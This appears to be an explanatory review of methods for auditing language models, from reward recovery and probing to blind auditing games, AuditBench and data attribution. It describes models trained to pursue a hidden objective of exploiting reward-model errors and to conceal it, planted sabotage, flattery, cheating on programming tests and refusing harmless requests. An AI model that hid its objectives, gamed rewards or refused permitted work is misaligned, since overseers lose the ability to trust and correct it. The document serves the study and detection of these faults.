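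Results from tests like these can still be ambiguous. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in vulnerable users and gave other users sound advice. This pattern is more selective than a blanket habit, but a model could produce it by linking certain cues to certain replies, without any goal of winning approval.

Auditors therefore have to decide whether they are investigating the training reward or the model's behaviour. A regulator checking whether a company trained on return visits needs evidence about the reward. A hospital considering the model needs to know what it will do, so a reward that left no trace in the model matters much less.

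### Recovering a known toxicity reward

Researchers can test a reward-recovery method by training a model on a known reward, then checking whether the method finds it. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward.

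To recover the reward, they paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original one. They then fitted a simple scoring layer on top of the original model's activations, training it to score the trained model's outputs higher by a clear margin and penalising it more when the toxic output scored higher. Sorting the outputs by toxicity built in a strong hint about the reward, which an auditor who didn't know the reward wouldn't have.

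The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. The test results in the appendix are lower. The smaller model's reward correctly identified 50% of toxic sentences and 99% of harmless ones, while the larger model's correctly identified 95% and 74%. The test set was evenly split, so overall accuracy was about 75% for the smaller model and 85% for the larger one.

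These scores measure agreement with human toxicity labels, but an auditor wants to know how well the recovered reward matches the reward used in training. The reward recovered from the larger model agreed with the training reward on 72% of test sentences. That is only slightly better than labelling every sentence harmless, which would have agreed on about 64%.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. On a standard set of prompts, the original training with the true reward had cut the smaller model's rate of toxic outputs from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training with the recovered reward cut it to 6.2%. The larger model's rate went from 23.7% to 22.2% with the true reward and 22.3% with the recovered one. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence, since the original training barely changed that model's rate.

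The method failed when RLHF had gone badly. In one case the recovered reward classified every test sentence as harmless. The theory predicts this, because a policy that training has hardly changed contains little information about its reward.

Each run also produced many different inferred rewards. For the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions over 60 rounds of fitting. They show eight that classified sentences about equally well. Some of these mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They consider this variety a strength, since a developer can choose the version that suits a task or average several. It is a drawback for an auditor, because at most one version can be the reward the developer used.

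### Contrasting a trained model with its reference

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, work with larger models and stay closer to the inversion formula. Their paper appears to be an unreviewed preprint. Their method needs only samples from the trained model and the reference policy. For each prompt, it mixes one response from the trained model with four from the reference policy, and trains a network to pick out the trained model's response. The network gives each response a score $R$, and its estimate that response $i$ is the right one is

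$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The best possible guess depends only on how much more likely each response is under the trained model than under the reference policy. The inversion formula uses the same ratio, so a network that guesses well has learned the reward, except for its scale. Beigi and colleagues prove that the reward is unique apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The scale remains unknown because β does not appear in the expression above, so the network learns the reward divided by β.

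They tested the method with Llama-2-7B and five known reward models, using about 50,000 prompts. The recovered rewards ranked responses much as the true ones did, with Spearman correlations from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper's introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 for every reward model, but its table contradicts this. Given two responses, the true and recovered rewards scored the same one higher 84–88% of the time. When the researchers trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred their responses to those of the original RLHF models in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

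These results are encouraging for ordinary responses, but a reconstruction can correlate highly with the true reward and still miss a rare, harmful preference. Suppose the true reward is a base score with a standard deviation of 1 across responses, plus a bonus of 2 for the 1% that flatter a lonely user. A reconstruction that matched the base score exactly but missed the bonus would still have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the true reward. If only 0.1% of the 50,000 prompts came from lonely users, the network would have only 50 examples to learn the bonus from.

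The researchers then look for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developer intended. They use a sparse autoencoder to split the recovered reward into features, then compare each feature's contribution on known examples of hacking with its usual contribution. They flag features that raise the reward and whose contribution on those examples is more than two standard deviations above normal.

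The tests covered three kinds of hacking: exploiting an imperfect reward in an artificial setup, padding answers, and refusing harmless requests. The flagged features included redundant restatement for padding and stock refusal phrases for refusals. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling hacked responses from ordinary ones.

| Kind of hacking | Training reward alone | Simple rule for the problem | Flagged features |
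|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect artificial reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

There is also some evidence that the features caused the behaviour. Penalising them in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnosis needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault. An auditor who has several hundred manipulative replies already knows that the model manipulates people, but the method could still help to describe what those replies have in common and to find more of them. It is less likely to discover a fault that nobody suspected. The experiments didn't test the method on sycophancy or on a reward for engagement.

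### Probing what the feedback taught

Two models can behave identically but process text differently, so their activations may contain evidence that their behaviour doesn't. In the peer-reviewed NeurIPS paper *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) used probes to compare the feedback a model received with what it learned from it. They define a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations during RLHF that improves the model's performance on the training task.

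In one task, the researchers trained three models of 70 to 160 million parameters to write positive film reviews, using rewards from a public lexicon in which people had rated words from −4 to +4. They then took review sentences and swapped in positive, neutral or negative words. They measured the distance between the model's activations for each positive or negative word and those for the neutral word, gave that distance the word's sign, and trained a probe to predict the result. If the model had learned the lexicon accurately, the probe's predictions should match the human ratings.

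The match was poor. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, ranged from 0.02 to 0.09, and only the 160-million-parameter model's result was statistically significant. A tau of 0.09 means that the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. The probes did better at predicting the sign, which they got right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones. Some errors were large, such as one probe's score of −0.8 for "precious", which had a reward of 2.7.

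An error like this could mean either that the model learned the wrong value for the word or that the probe decoded the activations incorrectly. The probe's errors were larger for words that the trained model rarely wrote, which fits the idea that a policy learns little about the reward for responses it seldom produces.

The other tasks used DPO to train models of up to 2 billion parameters on preferences for helpful or toxic responses. The probes classified these models' activations as positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy, but they only had to separate examples that another language model had rewritten to be good or bad. Probes on the activations of a model without preference training might have done just as well, and the reported results include no such comparison.

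As a further check, Marks and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify features that seemed relevant to the review task, then switched those features off. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, but stayed at 1.43 in the third. The features probably contributed to the reward in the first two models, though most of what those models had learned must have been elsewhere. They didn't test whether a probe could detect reward hacking.

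### Narrowing the candidates

One reply to these difficulties is that an auditor doesn't need the exact reward. Beigi and colleagues say their own method needs only a reward that explains how the model changed. Skalse and colleagues put the point more precisely, saying that ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. An auditor who wants to rule out a harmful reward can therefore stop once every remaining candidate is harmless.

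This works well for questions about prompts the auditor can test. If training made agreement more common on a set of prompts, the reward favoured agreement there in the sense that matters for training, whatever the value of β. The auditor only needs to assume that they have the right reference policy and that training pushed the policy towards higher reward.

The auditor can also put an upper limit on the size of a preference. Suppose the trained model and the reference policy each answer about 210 messages from lonely users, and both try to prolong the conversation in roughly 40% of replies. The margin of error on the rise in log-odds is then about 0.4, so if the measured rise is 0.1, the true rise is probably below 0.5. With β at 0.1, that puts the reward advantage for prolonging the conversation below 0.05. If the auditor knows only that β was between 0.01 and 0.5, the limit could be anything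 from 0.005 to 0.25.

However, the limit holds only if training was long enough and included enough relevant conversations to teach the model the preference. A strong reward for prolonging conversations could have an equally small effect on the model if training stopped early or included hardly any lonely users. The test result would still be reassuring about this version of the model, but the next version might behave much worse if the developer kept the same reward and trained for longer.

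Auditors must also decide which candidate rewards to consider. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a person would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, with eight possible answers such as "not amazing". They assumed that the speaker balances three aims: giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about a certain mix of honesty and kindness. Estimating the weights of these three aims is far easier than searching among all possible rewards.

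The method can't find an aim that isn't on the list. If a model praised bad cakes to bring people back, the analysis would probably show a high weight on making listeners feel good. These weights may also be hard to trace to a preference dataset. Murthy and colleagues trained two base models with two feedback datasets and two training methods, and found that the choice of base model seemed to affect the final weights more than the choice of feedback or method.

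Mixed rewards are harder to rule out than pure ones. Suppose a developer gives "keep the user returning" 30% of the weight and "help the user" 70%, using the scores in the earlier table. On the question about calling a friend, the combined reward still favours the helpful response by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model would usually suggest calling, so an auditor could rightly conclude that the developer did not train only for return visits. To detect the 30% weight, the auditor would need to know how strong the preference would be under pure helpfulness and notice that the model's preference is weaker.

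The developer's records can supply much of the information that an auditor can't infer from behaviour alone, including β, the reference checkpoint, the training prompts and the weight of each reward. An auditor with access to these records should use them to predict how training should have changed the model, then compare the prediction with samples from the reference and trained models. A large mismatch would suggest that the records are incomplete or that training taught the model something its developer didn't intend.

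## Blind audits of a model with a hidden objective

To find out how reliable their methods are, auditors need a model whose fault somebody already knows. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describe how they built one at Anthropic and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. (Samuel Marks is not the Marks who led the probe study in the previous section.)

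### Training a model to exploit reward-model errors

The planted fault was an objective called reward-model sycophancy, which means the model does whatever it has learned reward models score highly, even if users would dislike it. A model with this objective should adopt a new behaviour after reading that reward models favour it, while a model that only has habits from training should not.

The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and a list of 52 invented errors in reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. Another Claude model wrote 522,670 documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these errors. Training on the documents raised the average probability Haiku gave to the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the errors from 42% to 90%, but Haiku exploited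 the errors barely more than before.

The team then held back five errors and trained the model to exploit the other 47. They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 74,000 examples, after filtering out those where a held-back error could have applied. They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward for exploiting the 47. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it could.

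| Stage | The 47 trained errors | The 5 held-back errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The held-back behaviours included using colour words in Spanish and ending a poem with a verse about the poem. Their only link to the other 47 is the claim that reward models score them highly. When the team repeated the training without the documents, the rate of held-back behaviours rose only from 17% to 20%, so the documents account for most of the increase in the full training.

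Training did not fully exclude the held-back errors. The filter missed a few examples, and the reinforcement learning stage had no filter, so a response could earn reward for a trained behaviour while also showing a held-back one. A version trained without the fine-tuning stage still generalised, so the missed examples cannot be the only explanation.

In another test, the model was given several news articles, one of which reported a new reward-model error, such as a preference for code blocks. It then answered a question about a different article. The researchers measured how much more often it adopted the behaviour when the article attributed the preference to reward models than when it attributed it to another group, such as mathematicians. The difference was near zero before fine-tuning and grew during it. It also grew somewhat in the version trained without the documents, which the researchers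 couldn't explain, so this test is weaker evidence.

At first the model often attributed its behaviour to reward-model errors, for example in 23% of its answers when asked why it used an unconventional naming style in Python. To discourage this, the team included among the 47 trained errors a rule that reward models give extremely low scores to responses that admit to flaws in RLHF. They also used a quarter of the reinforcement learning prompts to try to extract the secret, and heavily penalised the model for revealing it. On new extraction attempts, the share of responses that discussed reward-model errors fell from 39% to 3%.

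### The blind game

The four teams knew nothing about the objective. They had about a day for an open investigation. The organisers would then show them the model's habit of adding a verse about the poem itself, and give them up to two more days to explain it. To win, a team had to attribute the habit to reward-model errors that the model had learned about, and list more than 90% of the 52 errors.

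Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. These included 4.5 million sequences of ordinary text, of which about 450 (0.01%) came from the documents about reward models. Someone reading sequences at random would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts to the model.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
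|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Odd behaviours, then a sparse autoencoder feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Leaked keywords and data search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | None | over 14 | over 70 |

The hours measure how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the invented errors. After that, the complete list was easy to get from the documents or by asking the model about the Oxford study.

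Team 1 used a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. One researcher entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the most active features. After checking almost 200, he found one that was also active on the documents about reward models. He identified the hidden objective before most of his teammates in California were awake, so the organisers made the others into Team 2.

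Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its quirks. They found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film. Similar features led them to 44 fine-tuning examples in which the organisers had accidentally left tags from the model's private planning notes. The team exposed more quirks by starting the model's replies with these tags. When they entered a list of the quirks, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model errors.

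Team 3 found the documents partly by luck. They searched the data for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional person in one of the training examples, and found a different Carlos Mendoza in one of the documents, because the model that wrote the documents kept reusing names. But they were about to succeed anyway, because they had collected hundreds of replies that began as a private note with the words "I should remember not to mention", and several went on to mention reward models or an Oxford study. Searching the data for either term would have revealed the documents at once.

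Team 4 came close to finding the hidden objective. When they asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, its average answer was 8.5. But they identified fewer than 15% of the model's quirks and never found their cause. Without the training data, they couldn't rule out that someone had trained each quirk into the model directly. The data would have helped them rule this out for several quirks, because it contained no examples of them.

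Team 3 never used the weights, so the training data seems to have determined which teams succeeded, but the teams also differed in size, skill and time spent. Even if only 40% of teams with data access could solve the game, there would be about a 6% chance that all three succeeded. Before the game, a colleague with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 had failed to find the objective of a prototype model in nine hours.

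### Methods tested one at a time

After the game, Marks and colleagues tested eight techniques separately. They already knew the hidden objective, so the results show what each technique can find when the auditor makes good choices. The table covers five of them. Having the model continue plain text and having it write the user's messages are two versions of one technique, which gets the model to write as someone other than the assistant.

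| Technique | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Training data | Half the matches for "AI model" were relevant, but fewer than 1 in 400 for "movie" with "recommend" |
| Search by meaning | Training data | Team 1's sentence found a relevant document in 20th place |
| Starting the model's reply | Prompts, with control of the reply's opening | 11% of replies mentioned RLHF or reward models |
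| Having the model continue plain text about "the assistant" | Prompts, without the chat format | 11.4% of continuations blamed reward-model errors |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Prompts, without the chat format | 1.2% of conversations revealed the errors |
| Adding noise to activations | Weights | Under 1% of replies revealed anything |

The two best prompting techniques worked without access to the model's weights or training data. An auditor would need about 25 samples from either technique for a 95% chance of at least one revealing response, compared with about 245 when the model writes the user's messages. The auditor would still have to notice that response. Team 3 had also sampled text from an empty prompt and received brief mentions of reward-model errors, but overlooked them.

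These techniques probably benefited from the documents, which had taught the model to describe its hidden objective. Most of the plain-text prompts also named one of the quirks, so an auditor would first have to spot some quirks.

Team 1's feature had seemed to expose something the model was concealing. Searching the data by meaning cast doubt on that success, because a small, separate language model could find the same documents from the same sentence without access to the audited model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives an example where the sparse autoencoder revealed more than such a search. Searching for an omelette recipe with chocolate finds other recipes, but while the model processes that recipe, features about reward-model errors are active alongside those about cooking.

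In six tests of this kind, the best such feature ranked between 18th and 62nd out of a million. An auditor could look through that many features, but to work out what they represent, the auditor would also need training data that activates them.

The researchers also strengthened and weakened features to see which ones caused a behaviour. Anthropic says this showed that the features were responsible for the chocolate. The paper's claim is more cautious, because some features about reward-model errors seemed to suppress the behaviour they should have promoted, and the team had chosen the best settings after seeing the results. For the last of the eight techniques, they looked at the 83 features that were nearly always active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and found two about reward-model errors. They thought of this test only after noticing one of those two, so it needs repeating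 on another model.

### An open replication that resisted prompting

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents and released the model and data. They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, pairing the responses to each prompt that exploited the most errors with those that exploited the fewest. The model generalised to five held-back errors better than a version trained only to imitate the high-scoring responses.

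A further round of DPO trained the model to keep its objective secret, and this worked better than Anthropic's original training. Confessions to an automated interrogator fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator had been told the secret. Having the model write the user's messages or continue plain text exposed the objective before the secrecy training but not after it. An auditor therefore can't treat a model's failure to reveal a hidden objective under these techniques as good evidence that it doesn't have one.

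The team did find one clue in the activations. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn, one was active both when the model exploited many different errors and on the documents describing those errors. The sparse autoencoder came from the original Llama model and was not trained on the documents. In ordinary text, however, the feature is active mainly on chemistry and other technical subjects. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a blind game, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have recognised its importance.

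### Replacing human auditors with agents

Human teams are expensive, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, replaced them with language models that use auditing tools. It reports that an investigator agent solved the original auditing game in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of several parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Single agents tended to fixate on their early ideas. A different agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours in other models.

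One hidden objective is too few for comparing auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. Several resemble faults that user approval might teach, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and trying to make users emotionally attached. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on 3,000 example conversations (mixed with ordinary ones) or on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. They combined each method with two kinds of secrecy training. One taught the model to imitate replies that concealed the behaviour, while the other used KTO to penalise confessions as well.

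The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. One tool provided summaries of conversations conducted by Petri, an open-source agent from Anthropic that probes models in invented scenarios.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs model internals | Success rate |
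|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with automatically generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with automatically generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | No | 30.9% |
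| Steering activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not need access to the audited model's internals. They had a second model write many varied prompts, which helped a lot because the auditor often failed to use the basic tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the auditor never tried it.

Access to internals helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned secrecy by imitation. The five tools that use internals raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering lowered this average by making models confess to faults they didn't have, and the other four tools averaged about 51%. The five tools made almost no difference on average with models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and received the same secrecy training. On models given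 KTO secrecy training, the tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than ordinary chat.

The training method affected the auditor's success as much as the tool did. Averaged across all tools, the auditor succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest models and 22.2% of the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received KTO secrecy training. Plain-text continuation with generated prompts reached 86.6% on the easiest models, but on the hardest, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

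Some results for individual behaviours are encouraging for audits of approval-trained models. The auditor reliably found flattery and emotional bonding through ordinary chat, because the models displayed them all the time. But it recognised deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 investigations. Petri's longer conversations raised that number to 41, but lowered the number for another behaviour, concern for animal welfare, from 60 to 37.

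The auditor didn't always reach the right conclusion from good evidence. When Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, the auditor mistook this for sycophancy. When the sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, the auditor kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so its success rates probably understate what a stronger auditor could achieve.

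### Do results from planted faults carry over?

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, for several reasons.

The auditors expected a fault. Team 1's successful sentence borrowed the phrase "potentially concerning" from the game's instructions. A researcher who is sure something is wrong will also read 200 features, but might stop at 20 if the model seemed normal. *AuditBench* has the same weakness, since every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised.

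In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared two benign ones. Clearing two models is weak evidence that false accusations are rare, because an auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs in concealment.

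**The training data included descriptions of the fault.** A reward based on clicks produces a dataset full of pleasing replies, with no document explaining that clicks favour flattery. In tests by Marks and colleagues, searching the data by meaning often worked when it contained descriptions of a quirk, but usually failed when it contained examples instead. An auditor of real preference data has only examples, so regression on the features of winning responses is more likely to help than a search for text describing the fault. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that real objectives may never appear in writing, and that keyword search is unlikely to work on real pretraining data.

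Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. Comparing activations before and after training let an agent infer the subject much more accurately than prompting did. A preference for flattery learned over a long RLHF run, alongside thousands of other lessons, may leave a more diffuse trace. Naturally occurring faults, such as one in the open model OLMo 2, are therefore a valuable comparison.

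The secrecy training may make these tests too hard. Commercial chatbots aren't trained to deny that they flatter people, and a model that learned flattery from thumbs-up clicks will probably flatter the auditor too. The difficult cases are more likely to be models that misbehave only with certain users, such as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments that encouraged harmful behaviour only in vulnerable users. *AuditBench* includes a similar model, which gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The auditor rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When the auditor used many generated prompts to make the model write users' messages, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. With this method, the auditor identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker secrecy training.

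In response to the objection that planted faults are artificial, Marks and colleagues compare their game to the practice exercises of computer security teams, and advise against firm conclusions about which technique is best. Sheshadri and colleagues reply that nobody knows which planted faults most resemble those of future models, so researchers should test tools on many kinds. Both replies are reasonable. A tool that fails on planted faults is unlikely to do better on subtler ones, but a 58% success rate on the benchmark is not an estimate of the chance of finding a fault in a commercial model.

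Agents can also audit ordinary models, but without a full list of a model's faults, nobody can calculate how many the audit missed. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that the tool, using 111 starting instructions, elicited deception and other misaligned behaviour from a group of 14 leading models. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave Petri real system prompts, tools and code, and its score for passing as real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Most of its conversations were therefore probably still distinguishable from real ones.

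### An order of work for each level of access

An auditor who has only a chat window should concentrate on describing the model's behaviour, because Team 4 spent over 70 hours looking for a cause without success. It makes sense to start with matched personas and conversations that should end, then have another language model write several hundred varied prompts. Long conversations are important for testing whether the model defers to mistaken users. The final report should describe what the model does and list several possible causes.

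An auditor who controls the text format can start the model's replies, have it continue plain text and have it write users' messages. A few hundred samples of each are enough to look for recurring names, studies or types of user. The auditor should ask the model directly about anything unusual, and run the same prompts on a related model to see whether the pattern is common. If nothing turns up, the model may be good at concealment, as the Llama replication was.

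An auditor who has the model's weights but not its training data should still start with prompting, which did better in *AuditBench* than tools that examine the model's internals. The auditor can then compare activations with those of the reference policy, if it is available, and inspect the features that are active during odd replies. Every suspicious feature needs a follow-up test in conversation, because a feature about programming or chemistry could be active for many reasons.

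**Training data.** An auditor with access to the training data should start there, first by clustering the documents, which requires no prior suspicion about what is wrong. When Marks and colleagues sorted their corpus into 1,000 clusters, a language model labelled one as research on reward-model biases, though sorting it into 200 clusters revealed nothing. The auditor should next search the data for descriptions of quirks found in conversation with the model, and then analyse what the winning responses in the preference pairs have in common. If the weights are available too, features that are active during a quirk can lead to relevant documents that a search would miss.

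A developer can do all of this and compare the findings with its records of the reward and each stage of training. It can also test its auditors by mixing clean models and models with planted faults into their work without saying which is which. If the auditors correctly clear 14 clean models in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that their false alarm rate is below 20%. The planted faults should include some that the model learned from examples alone, since those were the hardest to find.

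## Tracing a behaviour back to the training examples

An auditor who has found a fault in a model, and has its training data, can use data attribution methods to score each example by how much it contributed to the fault. The developer then removes the top-scoring examples or reverses their labels, retrains the model from the same starting checkpoint, and checks whether the fault has shrunk. This approach starts from a known behaviour, whereas filters for poisoned labels start from suspicious pairs, and relabelling by feature starts from a description of the dataset.

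Retraining without the suspect pairs is necessary because a pair can resemble the fault without having caused it. The fairest comparison is with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen pairs, since any two training runs differ a little. Measuring each pair's contribution exactly would take one training run for each of the 378,341 pairs in OLMo 2's preference dataset, and the effect of leaving out a single pair would probably be too small to detect. Every practical method therefore estimates these contributions.

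### Matching a behaviour to preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, estimate contributions by comparing activations. They need two checkpoints, one from just before DPO and one from just after. For a prompt $p$ that the two checkpoints answer differently, let $r_0$ be the earlier model's response and $r_1$ the later model's. They run both responses through the earlier model and average its activations at one layer over each response's tokens, written $\bar a$. The behaviour vector is the difference:

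$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0)$$

They calculate a similar vector for each preference pair $d$, using its winning response $r_d^+$ and losing response $r_d^-$:

$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-)$$

The behaviour vector gives the direction in which training moved the model's response, and $v_d$ gives the direction in which the pair's label pushes the model. The score is the cosine similarity of the two:

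$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}}\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

This is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first number measures how far a response goes along with a harmful request, and the second measures its length. If the activation is (1, 2) for the response before DPO and (4, 3) for the one after, the behaviour vector is the difference, (3, 1).

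| Preference pair | Winner minus loser | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Winner complies, loser refuses | (4, 2) | 0.99 |
| Winner is only longer | (0, 5) | 0.32 |
| Winner refuses, loser complies | (−3, 0) | −0.95 |
| Winner complies very slightly more | (0.3, 0.1) | 1.00 |

The second pair is unrelated to harmful requests but gets a positive score because the harmful response also happened to be longer. Xiao and Aranguri average the behaviour vectors of 150 prompts, which cancels out incidental differences that vary between prompts but not those that appear on every prompt. The last row shows that, because cosine similarity ignores size, a pair whose responses barely differ can outrank one that would change the model much more.

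### Contaminated labels in OLMo 2

To build OLMo 2's preference data, AllenAI sampled responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the winner, and another chosen at random became the loser. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model refused almost every harmful request that Xiao and Aranguri tried. Afterwards it still refused nearly all plain harmful requests, but it complied 7.63% of the time when the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The 32-billion-parameter model complied about 25% of the time. Ordinary safety tests rarely include such instructions, so they could easily miss the fault.

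Nobody had deliberately planted this behaviour, in which the model complied with harmful requests that came with formatting instructions. The top-ranked preference pairs were mostly harmful or offensive requests, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Before using the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri tested the averaged vector by adding it to the earlier model's activations. Harmful compliance rose from zero to 29% when the request included a formatting instruction and hardly changed otherwise, so the vector seems to represent this particular behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

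The researchers then removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched their labels, and repeated the DPO training each time. They compared their ranking with one from LESS, a method based on gradients (the weight changes that each example would cause), and one from GPT-5-mini, which rated how much more toxic the winner was than the loser. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to 120 prompts from real users, with 100 responses to each prompt. Training on the unchanged data gave 7.63%.

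| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Judge model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs selected by the activation ranking, or 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by about 63%, and switching the labels on those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%. These effects are large, but the order of the three methods is less certain, because the results of random removals alone ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%. The published margins of error, about half a point or less, cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. A developer who wants to lose as little data as possible might prefer the judge model, which halved harmful responses by removing only 3,000 pairs.

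Switching labels at random also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, so part of the 78% may not come from picking the right pairs. Switching 30,000 labels lowered the model's score on school maths problems from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever ranking the researchers used, and made the model refuse more harmless requests. Removing pairs didn't change the maths score and increased these refusals only slightly.

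Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge model. The $30 excludes the work of building the behaviour vector. To find their 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests and sampled 100 responses to each request from each checkpoint, both with and without formatting instructions. A judge model then had to rate all 3.2 million responses. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge doesn't need them. An auditor who already has enough prompts that trigger the fault would avoid most of the expense of this search.

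Xiao and Aranguri also traced the fault to the models that wrote the responses. They counted how many of each model's winning responses appeared in the top 3,000 pairs, then dropped every pair involving the four most over-represented models. Doing this with the activation ranking lowered the rate of harmful responses to 2.33%, and a variant that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately lowered it to 1.17%.

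However, the four models in that best result had written at least 24% of the winning responses, so dropping them removed at least about three times as much data as the other interventions. Dropping the four models chosen using the judge model's ranking still reduced the rate to 3.03%, although none of them were among the four from the activation ranking. If two separate groups of models can each account for more than half the fault, it is hard to say that any four were responsible. A comparison with four randomly chosen models would help.

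### Finding behaviours nobody specified

The same vectors can help an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong. Xiao and Aranguri took a random sample of real users' prompts and a random sample of training pairs, and calculated the similarity between every prompt and every pair:

$$S_{ij} = \cos\big(v^{(i)}_{\text{behaviour}},\, v^{(j)}_d\big)$$

They then reordered the table's rows and columns to put prompts with similar patterns next to one another, and did the same for pairs. A block of high values means that a group of pairs pushed the model in the direction it moved on a group of prompts. A person reads the examples in each block to work out what they have in common.

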